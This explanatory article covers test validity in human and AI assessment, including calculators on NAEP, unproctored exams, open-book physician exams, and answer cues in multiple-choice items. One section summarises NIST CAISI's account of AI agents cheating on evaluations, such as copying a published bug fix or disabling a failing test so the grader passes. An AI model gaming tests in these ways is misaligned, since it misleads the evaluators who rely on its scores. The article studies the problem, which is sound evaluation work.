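# When a Test Score Reflects Looking Up Answers, Tools or Test Familiarity Instead of the Skill Being Tested

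## What does it mean for a test to measure something other than the skill it names?

Tests measure skills indirectly. To measure a child's skill at arithmetic, a school sets some problems and counts the correct answers. That count can also depend on what the child could look up, which tools were available and how familiar the child was with that kind of test. Psychologists have had terms for this problem since the 1950s. Evaluators of AI systems have adopted them, partly because many of the systems they test can search the web and run programs during a test.

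A calculator on an arithmetic test is a simple case. In 1999 the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a programme that tests samples of schoolchildren across the United States, gave nine-year-olds ten whole-number problems. One group worked with pencil and paper, and a randomly chosen subsample could use calculators on the same problems. Loveless (2004) compared the results in *Computation Skills, Calculators, and Achievement Gaps*.

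| Operation | Correct, calculator available | Correct, pencil and paper |
|---|---|---|
| Addition (3 problems) | 87.0% | 78.4% |
| Subtraction (3 problems) | 89.2% | 59.7% |
| Multiplication (2 problems) | 87.9% | 42.5% |
| Division (2 problems) | 77.1% | 48.3% |
| Average of the four operations | 85.3% | 57.2% |

By Loveless's standard, which counts 80% correct as mastery, the two averages lead to opposite conclusions about the same ten problems. The 57.2% is evidence of how well American nine-year-olds could calculate on paper, while the 85.3% is evidence of how often they got the right answer when they had a calculator. The higher average also combines children who used the calculator with children who worked the problem out anyway, and NAEP kept no record of which children did which.

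The calculator's effect on scores also varied over time and between groups, so readers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. Between 1990 and 1999, scores rose by 2.4 percentage points with calculators and fell by 1.9 without them. Over the same years, the gap between black and white pupils narrowed by 4.1 points with calculators and widened by 3.1 without them. Whether arithmetic seemed to have improved, or schools seemed to have become more equal, therefore depended on whether pupils had calculators during the test.

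Loveless called the calculator results misleading for readers who take "knowing how to compute" to mean computing without help. Not everyone considered that the most important skill. In 1989, the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics had urged schools to give less of the curriculum to paper-and-pencil computation, and a teacher who agreed might reasonably find the 85.3% the more interesting number.

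### Constructs and validity

A test's *construct* is the skill or attribute its makers set out to measure, and an *item* is a single question or task. For Loveless, the construct was unaided computation, and each of the ten problems was an item. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union advise testers to define the construct precisely before they begin, because the definition limits what anyone can later claim from the results.

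Validity concerns the step from test items to the construct, the skill the test is meant to measure. *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation from Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the example of an AI system that answers 430 of 500 questions correctly. That result is a fact about those 500 questions, and concluding that the system reasons well goes a good deal further. According to the chapter, more items and tighter error bars make the count more exact but do nothing to justify the extra step.

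Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), argued that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and not to the test. A score depends on the items, the people answering them and the setting, so the conclusion drawn from it is what needs defending. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a rulebook that the American professional associations AERA, APA and NCME have published jointly since 1966, is based on the same view. Whether the ten NAEP problems are valid therefore depends on what someone concludes from the results. The pencil-and-paper results support a conclusion about unaided computation. The calculator results do not, though they may support one about what children can do with ordinary equipment.

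A *confound* is a factor that affects the score alongside the construct, or in place of it, so that the score alone cannot separate the two. The Stanford chapter gives a hypothetical example of a programming test that produces very stable rankings and passes every internal consistency check. Its makers copied the items from a popular tutorial site, and the top systems are the ones whose training data included that site, so the test ranks systems by how well they memorised the site's solutions. Running it again would give the same ranking and the same wrong conclusion, because repeating a test or adding items reduces random error but not this kind of confound.

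The Stanford chapter uses the case to motivate a stricter definition than Messick's, taken from the psychologist Denny Borsboom: a test is valid for a construct if the construct exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. The programming test fails this definition because memorisation caused the differences in scores. Testers cannot apply the definition from the results alone, because different causes can produce the same pattern of right and wrong answers. The chapter therefore keeps Borsboom's definition of validity but follows Messick in establishing it by gathering evidence for one interpretation against its rivals.

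### The two threats

Messick named two ways an interpretation of a test score can fail, and he thought both occur in every assessment. One, *construct underrepresentation*, occurs when a test is too narrow to cover the whole construct. For example, the NAEP test for nine-year-olds contained only two division problems, and Loveless warned that two problems cannot show how well children divide in general.

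*Construct-irrelevant variance* means that the test is too broad, so differences in scores come partly from something outside the construct. Messick distinguished two kinds. Irrelevant difficulty makes scores too low for the people it affects. For example, a science test in dense prose will understate what poor readers and pupils still learning English know about science. Irrelevant easiness makes scores too high. It arises when the format of an item gives the answer away, when a test of unaided computation allows a calculator, or when the material happens to be familiar, as when a musician in a sight-reading test receives a piece that he or she has already practised. Both kinds can occur in one test, but they do not cancel out, because they usually affect different people.

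Deciding what counts as irrelevant is harder than these examples suggest. Messick called it "a tricky and contentious issue" and took his illustration from the same teachers' council that had argued against paper-and-pencil drill. Skill in explaining mathematics could count as contamination in a test of mathematical knowledge, but the council's standards described a broader construct, "mathematical power", that properly included communication. Relevance also depends on how the score is used. If an employer only wants to predict job performance and the job involves reading, a test that rewards reading does no harm. People can disagree in the same way about whether using a tool is part of an ability, and the scores cannot settle the question.

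### How evaluators test AI systems

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text and produces text in reply to a prompt. The older way of testing one resembles a written exam. The model answers each item, and a scoring program compares the answer with a key. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of items with a scoring rule, used to compare models.

Messick's categories also apply fairly well to AI benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) discusses GSM8K, a well-known benchmark of school math word problems whose construct is multi-step reasoning. A model might reason correctly but make an arithmetic mistake, so the benchmark's creators addressed this possible confound by giving their model a calculator. Using a calculator spoiled the evidence about the construct in the NAEP case, but here withholding one might have done so. *Measuring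 what Matters* suggests going further by letting models answer with a mathematical expression that the scoring program evaluates, so that every model gets the same help regardless of who runs the test.

Irrelevant difficulty is also common. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed require answers in a particular structured format, and a model that handles the format badly will seem to lack the skill. A total score can't show which of these things has happened. *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark on which average accuracy kept rising. The rise is equally consistent with a real gain in ability and with test questions having leaked into the training data, and only the answers to individual items could help tell these apart.

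Many newer tests involve an *agent*, meaning a model that works in steps and acts through *tools* such as web search or a command line. It reads the task, runs a command, looks at the result and decides what to do next, perhaps hundreds of times. The *harness* is the software around the model that supplies its instructions and tools and limits its time and spending. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, separates the part of the harness that lets a model act from the part that hands out tasks and grades the results. It notes that a test of an agent is a test of the model and harness together. The same model may well get a different score in a different harness.

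The *transcript* is the full record of everything the agent wrote, read and did during an attempt. Scoring often uses only the final state, not the transcript. If the task was to book a flight, the scoring program checks whether the booking exists in the database, whatever the agent claims in its last message. This is sensible, since the booking is what the customer wants, but the score doesn't show how the agent made it.

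Someone sitting a written exam can affect the mark only by writing on the paper, and cannot reach the answer key. An AI agent works inside a computer with general-purpose tools, which may be able to reach the answer on the website that hosts the benchmark, in a file the test's makers forgot to delete, or in a later version of the program the agent is supposed to repair. *AI models can cheat on evaluations* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, attributes the problem to agents' flexibility. The ability to write and run code makes an agent useful, but it also opens many ways to a passing score that nobody planned.

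### Cheating as a fault of measurement

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government. Hamin and Edelman give the center's definition of cheating in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. A model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task's makers wanted to measure and how they built it, and solves the task "in a way that subverts the validity of the measurement." They divide cheating into two categories and report examples of successful cheating in each from CAISI's test logs.

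*Solution contamination* occurs when a model gets information that improperly reveals the solution. In its longer account, CAISI considers this improper when the information goes beyond what the evaluators intended and beyond what would be available in the real situation the task imitates. For example, a benchmark might ask an agent to fix a bug in public software that someone fixed years ago, with the fix now online. An agent that downloads the current version and copies the fix has done something no programmer facing a new bug could do, so its score is a poor guide to how it would handle one. By the same standard, reading the software's public manual would usually be legitimate, because a working programmer has the manual too.

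Looking up answers during a test differs from *training contamination*, in which the model learned from the test items or their answers before the test began. A benchmark published after a model's release cannot have been in that model's training data, but an agent can still find the answers during the test.

In *grader gaming*, the agent satisfies the scoring rule without doing the task the rule was meant to check, and it can do this without a borrowed answer. For example, the evaluator wants a fault repaired, but the scoring program checks only that the software passes its tests, so the agent disables the failing test. Both of CAISI's categories produce what Messick called irrelevant easiness, but they need different fixes. To prevent grader gaming, evaluators need a better scoring rule. In solution contamination, the rule may be sound and the submitted answer correct, but it is unclear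 where the answer came from. Solution contamination is therefore more similar to the calculator case, and to every other case in which a test-taker looks something up.

A mismatch between what a test is meant to measure and how it is built can also lower a model's score, a case CAISI's definition doesn't cover. Anthropic's guide describes a simulated airline task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy. The model failed the task as written, although its solution was better for the customer than the one the test's makers had in mind.

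CAISI uses the word "cheating" more narrowly than a school would. A pupil who cheats has broken a rule and generally knows it. CAISI counts a shortcut as cheating if it goes against the evaluator's intent, whether or not the agent broke a stated rule or understood, or ought to have understood, that the shortcut was unwelcome. An agent that has a search tool, and no instruction against using it, may look up an answer in something like good faith, but its score is just as weak as evidence that it could have worked the answer out. NIST treats willingness to go against the spirit of instructions as a separate question, important for other reasons. But if one model takes the shortcut and another keeps to what the evaluator plainly wanted, comparing their scores unfairly penalises the second.

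So the definition leans heavily on the evaluator having had a clear intention in the first place. That is often doubtful.

### How often benchmarks come with a stated construct

Bean and colleagues studied this in language-model benchmarks. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, the latest from 2024, and filtered them first by keyword and then with a language model. Twenty-nine expert reviewers made the final selection and examined the 445 articles that remained, each presenting a new or substantially changed benchmark.

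Of these, 78.2% defined what they were measuring. Reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested, meaning that the term, such as "harmlessness", had many competing meanings or no clear one. That leaves about four in ten benchmarks with a construct that was both defined and widely agreed. Some evidence that the benchmark measured its construct appeared in 53.4% of the articles. That figure is generous because it includes articles whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

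These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so different reviewers would probably have produced somewhat different numbers. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released outside conferences, some of which are influential. Neither weakness seems large enough to overturn the main finding that many benchmarks are released without a settled definition of what they measure.

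The gap matters most for broad constructs. In 61.2% of the benchmarks, the construct was a composite of several abilities. Bean and colleagues mention "agentic capabilities" as one such composite, and that label might well cover finding information. Unless the benchmark's creators have written down whether it does, two evaluators can read the same transcript of an agent copying an answer from a web page and disagree about whether anything went wrong.

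## How much do people's scores change when they can look things up or use a calculator?

Some researchers who study human tests compare supervised tests with unsupervised ones, where people can break the rules by looking things up. Others give only some candidates a reference work or a calculator. The reported effects range from almost nothing to gaps like the one in the NAEP figures, where nine-year-olds with calculators scored 28 percentage points higher than those without. Much of the variation seems to depend on how much of the work of answering a question the outside help can do.

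### Tests without a supervisor

Steger, Schroeders and Gnambs (2020) pooled 49 studies with 100,434 participants in *A Meta-Analysis of Test Scores in Proctored and Unproctored Ability Assessments* ("proctored" means supervised). On average, people scored 0.20 standard deviations higher when unsupervised (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.31). A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average, which gives a common unit for tests marked on different scales. On an intelligence test with the usual standard deviation of 15, the difference would be three points, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile.

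An average gain of 0.20 standard deviations is small if everyone gains the same amount. But the average would also be 0.20 if one person in ten gained two standard deviations by cheating and the other nine gained nothing.

The difference between unsupervised and supervised scores was significantly smaller on tests whose answers are hard to find on the internet. Scherrer, Petry and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement*, point out that the three other candidate explanations had no significant effect: the stakes of the test, measures against cheating, and the choice between paper and computer. They also describe a randomised experiment by Karim and colleagues (2014) with 295 American adults. Unsupervised participants outscored supervised ones on questions they could search for, but not on Raven's matrices, a set of abstract visual puzzles.

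The gap between supervised and unsupervised scores is larger when answers are easy to look up, which is fairly good evidence that some people were looking them up. Steger and colleagues considered reduced anxiety as a partial explanation for their result, since supervision might lower scores by making people nervous, even if it prevents no cheating. But nervousness should affect scores on visual puzzles as well as factual questions.

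More recent studies roughly fit this pattern. Scherrer and colleagues found 14 that compared average scores with and without supervision, mostly on university exams. Supervised students scored lower in nine of them, two found no difference, and three gave mixed results. But of nine studies that used intelligence tests, five found no difference, and only three found that unsupervised people scored higher on some tests or in some samples. Most of those tests consisted of reasoning problems, for which a search engine is little help.

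People can also cheat without searching, for example by writing down the items in a memory test. Scherrer and colleagues therefore ran their own experiment in spring 2025 with 226 adults in Germany, recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. The participants did tasks in four areas: reasoning, short-term memory, processing speed and divergent thinking (producing many original ideas). Among those who had agreed to webcam recording, the researchers recorded a randomly chosen 74 and left the other 75 unrecorded. Another 77 had declined recording from the start.

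| Ability (average score) | Recorded | Unrecorded at random | Declined recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.00 | −0.21 | −0.19 |
| Short-term memory | −0.01 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Processing speed | −0.01 | −0.32 | −0.24 |
| Divergent thinking | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.12 |

These scores come from a statistical model that sets the recorded group at about zero. They are not in units of standard deviation, and the standard deviations within the groups ranged from about 0.3 to 0.9. Overall, recording made no significant difference, but its effect varied with the ability being tested (p = 0.006). Only in memory, where the researchers had expected cheating to be easiest, did both unrecorded groups do better than the recorded group, and none of the memory differences was significant on its own.

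The memory tasks also failed a check called *measurement invariance*, which tests whether items relate to the underlying ability in the same way in every group. For instance, if unsupervised people photograph a list of numbers, that item becomes easier for them than their other answers would predict. Four memory tasks differed between groups, but not in the consistent direction that cheating would produce. Two were relatively harder for the recorded group, one was relatively easier, and the fourth showed a mixed pattern.

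This experiment doesn't refute the 0.20 difference, because with about 75 people in each group, a true difference of that size would reach statistical significance only about one time in four. Participants also received a fixed £25.84 for about two and a half hours of work, so they had no financial reason to score well and, if anything, had a reason to finish quickly.

When the researchers watched the recordings, they saw three of the 74 people cheat by taking notes or using a phone. Others may have cheated unnoticed, because the screen wasn't recorded and someone who opened a second browser window could have looked much like someone thinking. The 74 people also knew that a camera was on, which may have discouraged some of them from cheating.

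### Averages and rankings

Outside help can change the average score, how test-takers rank, or both. These changes are easy to confuse because a single figure for the effect of outside help usually describes only the average. The invented example below shows four candidates' scores on a closed-book exam and three possible sets of open-book scores, each with an average ten points higher.

| Candidate | Closed book | Everyone gains 10 | The strongest gain most | The weakest gains most |
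|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 90 | 100 | 80 |
| Ben | 70 | 80 | 85 | 70 |
| Cleo | 60 | 70 | 65 | 65 |
| Dan | 50 | 60 | 50 | 85 |
| Average | 65 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Correlation with closed book | | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.14 |

The correlation in the bottom row measures how closely two sets of scores follow each other. It is 1 when a straight line converts one set exactly into the other, and about 0 when knowing one doesn't help predict the other. If everyone's score rises by the same amount, the correlation is still 1, so it doesn't show the rise. The average is the same in the column where the order stays the same and the column where Dan goes from last to first, so it doesn't show the change in order.

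Whether the order or the level of the scores matters depends on what they are used for. A university that admits the best hundred applicants needs the right order, so adding the same number of points to every score doesn't change who gets in. A licensing board that passes everyone above a fixed mark also needs the scores themselves to be accurate. With a pass mark of 70, two of the four candidates pass the closed-book exam, but three pass when everyone gains ten points.

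There is less evidence on rankings than on averages. In a 2018 version of their meta-analysis, Steger and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.58 between supervised and unsupervised scores. This estimate came from only five studies with 1,280 participants, and its confidence interval ran from 0.38 to 0.78. They interpreted the correlation as a sign of "considerable rank order changes".

Chan and Ahn (2023), in *Unproctored online exams provide meaningful assessment of student learning*, found almost the same number but drew the opposite conclusion. When American universities closed in March 2020, many students who had taken supervised exams in a classroom took the rest of their exams at home without supervision. Chan and Ahn compared scores from before and after the move for 1,998 students in 18 courses at one large Midwestern university. The correlation was 0.59, and it was positive in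 every course. They described the online exams as giving "strikingly similar assessments" of what students had learned.

The disagreement is about what to compare the 0.59 correlation between supervised and unsupervised exam scores with. Even two supervised exams don't agree perfectly, since students have bad days and do better on some topics than others, so 0.59 is poor only if perfect agreement is the standard. Chan and Ahn therefore looked at nine of the courses in semesters when all the exams were in person. The correlation between scores in the first and second halves of those semesters was 0.74, which they treat as the most anyone could reasonably expect.

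If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.74 means that about 77% of the students in the top half on the early exams will be in the top half again later. At 0.59 it is about 70%, and with no correlation it would be 50%. So the ranking at home was somewhat less consistent, but most of the consistency remained.

Even that loss may not be due to the lack of supervision. Teaching had also moved online, in the first months of a pandemic, which may have made students' results less predictable. When Chan and Ahn compared only the nine courses with data from both kinds of semester, the gap shrank to 0.63 versus 0.74 and was no longer statistically significant.

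Chan and Ahn also looked for a more specific sign of cheating. Students who had done badly in the classroom had the most to gain by cheating at home. If those students had cheated successfully, their early scores would have predicted their later ones poorly, and the line relating the two would have flattened at the lower end. Because the line stayed straight, Chan and Ahn conclude that cheating was either uncommon or, more probably, ineffective. Students who have skipped the lectures and not read the textbook may not find the right page in time, or understand it when they do.

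This result may not extend to other courses, because instructors volunteered their data, and those who did may have set exams that were harder to cheat on. Chan and Ahn tested for selection by checking whether small courses with unusually high correlations were over-represented, and found that they weren't. But that test could not show whether the volunteers as a group set better exams than their colleagues. The data also could not rule out that nearly everyone cheated and benefited about equally.

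### Physicians with a reference work

Studies of cheating are limited because researchers don't know who cheated. Exams that permit a reference work avoid this problem. In the United States, physicians have to pass further exams during their careers to keep their board certification, and many complained that a closed-book exam bore little resemblance to practice, where they look things up every day.

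In *Effect of access to an electronic medical resource on performance characteristics*, Lipner, Brossman and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 825 physicians to a closed-book or an open-book exam, with either the usual time or an extra 15 minutes. Everyone answered the same 120 questions. The open-book groups could consult UpToDate, an online clinical reference that most of the participants already used at work. These groups opened it for 45% of the questions, according to I.M. Matters' *‘Open-book’ format does not appear to affect MOC test performance* (2017).

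The clearest effect was on time. Physicians with the reference took an average of 110.3 seconds per question, 39% longer than the 79.2 seconds taken without it.

The open-book exams were also slightly better at separating strong candidates from weak ones. A question's *discrimination* is how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with the candidate's ability. Average discrimination was 0.34 in the closed-book exams and 0.39 in the open-book ones, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

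Kuehn (2017), reporting on the trial for the medical news service Medscape, wrote that UpToDate helped the more skilled physicians more, rather than letting weaker ones catch up. This matches the invented column where the strongest candidates gain most. A likely reason is that UpToDate is organised by condition and treatment, while an exam question typically describes a patient. A physician who has no idea what is wrong with the patient does not know what to look up, and less than two minutes is little time to work it out.

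The effect on scores is less clear. The American Board of Internal Medicine, which sets the exam, concluded that open-book access would probably have little effect on the pass rate (ABIM, 2017). The average score could still rise. In the invented example, when the strongest candidates gain most, the average goes up by ten points, but only Ana and Ben reach the pass mark of 70, and they would have passed anyway.

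Lipner and colleagues also found that one dominant factor accounted for the pattern of answers with or without the reference, and took this to mean that the exam was still measuring the same skill. This evidence is reasonable but not conclusive, because if physicians who know more medicine also find things in UpToDate faster, the two skills would look like a single factor even if the open-book exam relied more on searching.

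The trial exam had no effect on anyone's certification, so some physicians may not have tried as hard as on a real one. The board also had an interest in the result. It employed three of the four named researchers, its foundation paid for the participants' incentives, and it was already planning to allow outside resources from 2018. These facts don't undermine the randomisation. The trial covered only one reference work and one specialty.

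*Effects and Unforeseen Consequences of Accessing References on a Maintenance of Certification* (2018) compared 546 physicians who took a real medical subspecialty exam between 2013 and 2016, some with access to references and some without. After adjustment for their scores on their original certification exam, those with references averaged 534 and those without averaged 473. The gap is roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation, about three times the average advantage of unsupervised testing. Because the comparison relied on statistical adjustment rather than random assignment, some of the gap may reflect other differences between the groups. But it at least shows that references can help a lot on an exam where the result counts.

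Time pressure also increased. Physicians with references were about 13 times as likely as those without to finish a section with less than a minute to spare. Only 54% of those surveyed after the ABIM trial said they had enough time to look things up. When an open-book test has a strict time limit, candidates also have to decide which questions are worth a search. The same change to a test can therefore create both what Messick called irrelevant easiness and irrelevant difficulty, here perhaps for the same person.

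Access to outside resources doesn't make every question easier. In *Examining the Construct Stability of the Family Medicine Certification Scale*, O'Neill, Stelter and Wang compared the difficulty of 298 questions in a one-day exam and in a longitudinal version, which physicians take over a longer period with more time and outside resources. In the longitudinal version, 128 questions were easier, 60 were harder and 110 showed no significant change.

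### Why calculators help on some questions and not on others

Researchers can study the same pattern more exactly with calculators, because a calculator does only the arithmetic and the candidate has to do everything else.

Bridgeman, Cline and Levin (2008), in *Effects of Calculator Availability on GRE Quantitative Questions*, studied how calculators affect scores on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a test for applicants to graduate school. The test's maker, ETS, was considering adding an on-screen calculator. In autumn 2003, 13,159 people volunteered to take an extra section of 28 questions at the end of the regular exam. The researchers randomly assigned them to take one of six versions of this section with or without a calculator. To keep the volunteers trying, they offered $250 to each of the 100 people who did best relative to their regular score.

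The calculator made very little difference on most questions. The same three researchers give the results for all 168 questions in ETS's compendium of research on the GRE. The percentage of correct answers changed by no more than two points on 109 of them and by more than five points on only 15. Men's average total score rose from 642 to 654 and women's from 563 to 574, both increases of less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

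Thirteen of the 15 questions were ordinary multiple-choice questions, and only two were quantitative comparisons, although the study included nearly as many comparison questions as multiple-choice ones. Quantitative comparison questions ask the candidate to decide which of two quantities is larger, usually with little calculation. Before the experiment, three test developers predicted fairly accurately which questions a calculator would affect. The questions they picked became about four percentage points easier.

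The gains also varied with difficulty and were largest on medium-difficulty questions. Most candidates could already do the arithmetic in the easy questions, so the calculator prevented few mistakes. The hardest questions were hard because of their concepts, and a calculator doesn't help someone who can't see how to set up a problem.

This explains most of the contrast with the NAEP results. Loveless's ten problems tested only arithmetic, which a calculator does for the student. On the GRE, arithmetic was a minor step toward an answer. ETS wanted to measure reasoning rather than arithmetic, and supported the calculator partly because it would keep trivial mistakes from lowering the scores of people who reasoned well.

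On one question, 71% of those who switched the calculator on answered correctly, compared with 27% of those who had it and left it off. That 44-point gap can't be attributed to the calculator alone, because its users had averaged 657 on the regular exam and the non-users 567, so the users were probably better at mathematics to begin with. The researchers could separate the effect of having a calculator from these differences only because they had assigned calculators at random.

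Calculator habits may have changed since 2003. On about half of the questions that year, fewer than a fifth of the people with a calculator used it. By autumn 2012, a year after ETS introduced the on-screen calculator for everyone, candidates used it on about 75% of their answers, according to a later ETS-published analysis of 20 test sections. The small gains of 2003 may therefore understate what practised users gain, because those gains come from people who mostly ignored the calculator.

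Older research on the SAT, the American college admissions test, found a larger effect than the average gain of about one percentage point on the GRE. ETS summarises an experiment by Bridgeman, Harvey and Braswell (1995) as showing that mathematics questions generally become easier when calculators are available. A more serious problem was that calculators changed what some questions measured. Dorans and Lawrence (1994), in *Optional Use of Calculators on a Mathematical Test*, identified SAT questions that tested quite different skills with and without a calculator, and judged them unsuitable for a test that permits one. In an invented example, deciding on paper whether the square root of 50 is greater than 7 requires some understanding of square roots, while someone with a calculator only has to press the right key. Raising the pass mark would not fix such a question, because it would still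 not test the intended skill.

Calculators can also distort comparisons between people who took different editions of an exam. To put the editions on a common scale, test makers often include some shared questions, known as an *anchor*. If one group does better on the anchor, test makers infer that it is more able and adjust the scales accordingly. If only that group had calculators, the adjustment would treat the help they gave as ability, and the error would affect every score on the new scale. Dorans and Lawrence showed that both groups must take the anchor under the same conditions, or else test makers need a separate study to work out a correction.

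### Tests that a chatbot can answer

Steger and colleagues suggested reserving unsupervised testing for tasks that are hard to search for. That was sensible when people could only look up answers that someone had already written. A chatbot can answer a question that nobody has asked before, so writing new questions no longer stops people from getting the answers elsewhere.

Scherrer and colleagues therefore propose replacing searchability with a broader idea, "cheatability", which covers any aid that would improve the score. They note that chatbots can solve verbal reasoning and divergent-thinking tasks, which a search engine would hardly have helped with. They expect less of a problem with tests of processing speed, because consulting anything wastes time, and with figural matrices, because the reasoning involved is hard to convey. The exception for matrices seems doubtful, because a person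 could give a chatbot a photograph of the puzzle instead of describing it, and cheaters in their own experiment did photograph the screen.

That experiment is some of the most recent evidence on unsupervised testing, and there was no sign in it that chatbots had raised scores. People who worked without a camera did not do better in reasoning or divergent thinking, although chatbots were freely available to them in the spring of 2025. But they had nothing to gain from a good score. Scherrer and colleagues also did not give a chatbot to one group and withhold it from another, as Lipner and colleagues did with UpToDate, so their results can't show how many points a chatbot would add for someone determined to use it.

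According to Scherrer and colleagues, another 2025 study, by Norrøne and Nordmo, tested 487 members of the Norwegian Armed Forces in a higher-stakes setting. They took reasoning tests, including matrices and word similarities, with and without supervision. The study found no difference in average scores and minimal cheating. This suggests that unsupervised scores can still be useful when something depends on them, though military selection may well discourage cheating more than a university course does.

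University exams are a greater worry. Chan and Ahn's reassuring result dates from the spring of 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released, and their explanation for it no longer holds. They thought cheating had been ineffective because students who hadn't learned the material couldn't make good use of a textbook or a website. A chatbot returns a finished answer, which a student can copy without understanding the question or the answer. The students who know least then have the most to gain, as Dan did when he overtook everyone else. If the whole class uses the same chatbot, scores will tend to bunch near the top, and the small differences that remain will be a poor guide to who learned the subject.

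Chan and Ahn warned that their correlation would overstate the value of later online exams if cheating became more common and more effective. They advised instructors to set fewer questions that test memory and more that require reasoning and application. That would have helped against search engines, but chatbots can answer those questions too.

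## How much of a score can come from knowing the test rather than the subject?

A candidate with no book, phone or calculator can still outscore someone who knows the subject equally well. The wording of the options may point to the right answer, or the candidate may have practiced more with that kind of test or seen some of the questions before. The same is true of language models, and researchers can study these effects more directly in models than in people because they can retrain a model and run the same test again.

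### Cues in the questions

Psychologists call the skill of exploiting a test's format *test-wiseness*. Millman, Bishop and Ebel defined it in 1965 as the "capacity to utilize the characteristics and formats of the test", or of the test-taking situation, to get a high score. *The Relationships between Test-Wiseness*, which quotes their definition, traces the idea to Thorndike in 1951. According to ITB Academic Tests' *What is test wiseness?*, test-wise strategies work best on multiple-choice tests, where they can lead candidates to the right option whether or not they have understood the content.

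The correct option in a multiple-choice question is often the longest, because the examiner has taken care to make it exactly true. Another cue is a word from the question that appears in only one option. If two options mean the same thing, the candidate can cross out both, because only one option can be right. *Assessing the Test-Wiseness of health science students* (1985) describes two 24-question tests of how well students use six such cues. Thirty-nine new medical students averaged 64.1% on one test and 65.7% on the other. The correlation between their scores on the two tests was 0.68, so students seem to differ fairly consistently in this skill.

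*Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT* (Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues, 1990) reports an experiment in which undergraduates answered SAT reading questions without seeing the passages. Each question had five options, so blind guessing would earn about 20%, but the students scored well above that. Those with higher verbal SAT scores did better without the passages, and the questions that ordinary candidates found hard were hard for these students too. The researchers concluded that the reading task substantially measured something other than reading comprehension.

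Shortly before the College Board introduced a revised SAT, Powers and Wilson (1993) tested it for the same weakness in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*. They gave the reading questions without the passages to 350 high school juniors and compared their results with those of 10,000 students who had taken the new test in trials. The juniors did better than chance but worse than the students who had the passages, by as much as 21 percentage points on some questions (Education Week, 1994). A later study of the revised test, *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I*, also found that students without the passages scored much better than chance, and it classified more than 60% of the questions as flawed.

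Researchers at ETS disputed what these results meant. Freedle and Kostin (1996), in *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test*, reanalysed several of the critical studies and examined the clues that questions about one passage give about each other. Together, the questions may reveal the passage's topic, its author's attitude and some of its claims. Piecing these together is quite close to reading comprehension. Katz and Lautenschlager replied to an earlier version of this criticism in *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, pointing again to the high correlation between performance with and without the passages.

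That correlation is inconclusive, because someone who reads a lot will probably be better both at understanding passages and at guessing what a missing one said. Candidates who can answer questions without the passage may still use it when they have it. But their success shows that a candidate can earn part of the score without reading the text, so a score of 40% doesn't mean that they understood 40% of it.

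Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, ran a similar experiment on language models, deleting the question and leaving only the options. They tried four models on MMLU, ARC (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a short description). In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the models did significantly better than they would have by always choosing the most common answer letter. On HellaSwag, with four options per question, Meta's LLaMA-2 chose correctly 58.5% of the time.

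The models might have memorised the benchmarks, so the researchers also showed them each question with the correct answer repeated as all four options. Only a model that remembered the correct letter from its training could then do better than chance. The models beat the baseline only once, by a small margin. This test can't detect every form of memorisation, but it makes exact recall an unlikely explanation for most of the 58.5%.

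A question that appears in *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) shows how options can give the answer away. A test-taker sees only these four:

- used motor oil
- used soda can
- used styrofoam plates
- left over medicine

One way to choose is to notice that the can is the only option connected with a drink. This takes no knowledge of the subject, and it happens to give the right answer. Another way is to notice that oil, styrofoam and medicine all need special disposal, guess that the question is about recycling, and answer that question. The missing question did ask which item belongs in a recycling bin. Someone who can see the question gets a further clue, because the singular "this item" makes the plates a less likely answer.

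Both routes earn the same mark, but only the odd-one-out route avoids the knowledge that the question was meant to test. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tried to tell the routes apart by reading what models wrote while choosing an answer. It tested 12 more recent models, and GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC from the options alone. Letting models reason before answering significantly raised accuracy in 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark when they saw only the options, compared with 25 when they had the full question.

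The researchers then classified 180 pieces of written reasoning from three models. Some relied on shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, eliminated false ones or tried to work out the missing question. When a model guessed the question on ARC, its guess matched the real question's meaning 83% of the time if it then chose the correct answer, and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, although these samples passed three standard checks.

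Sometimes a shallow cue is easy to remove. One ARC question asked which item best demonstrates an exothermic reaction (one that releases heat): a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because everything else belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model wrongly picked the glass bottle as the odd one out.

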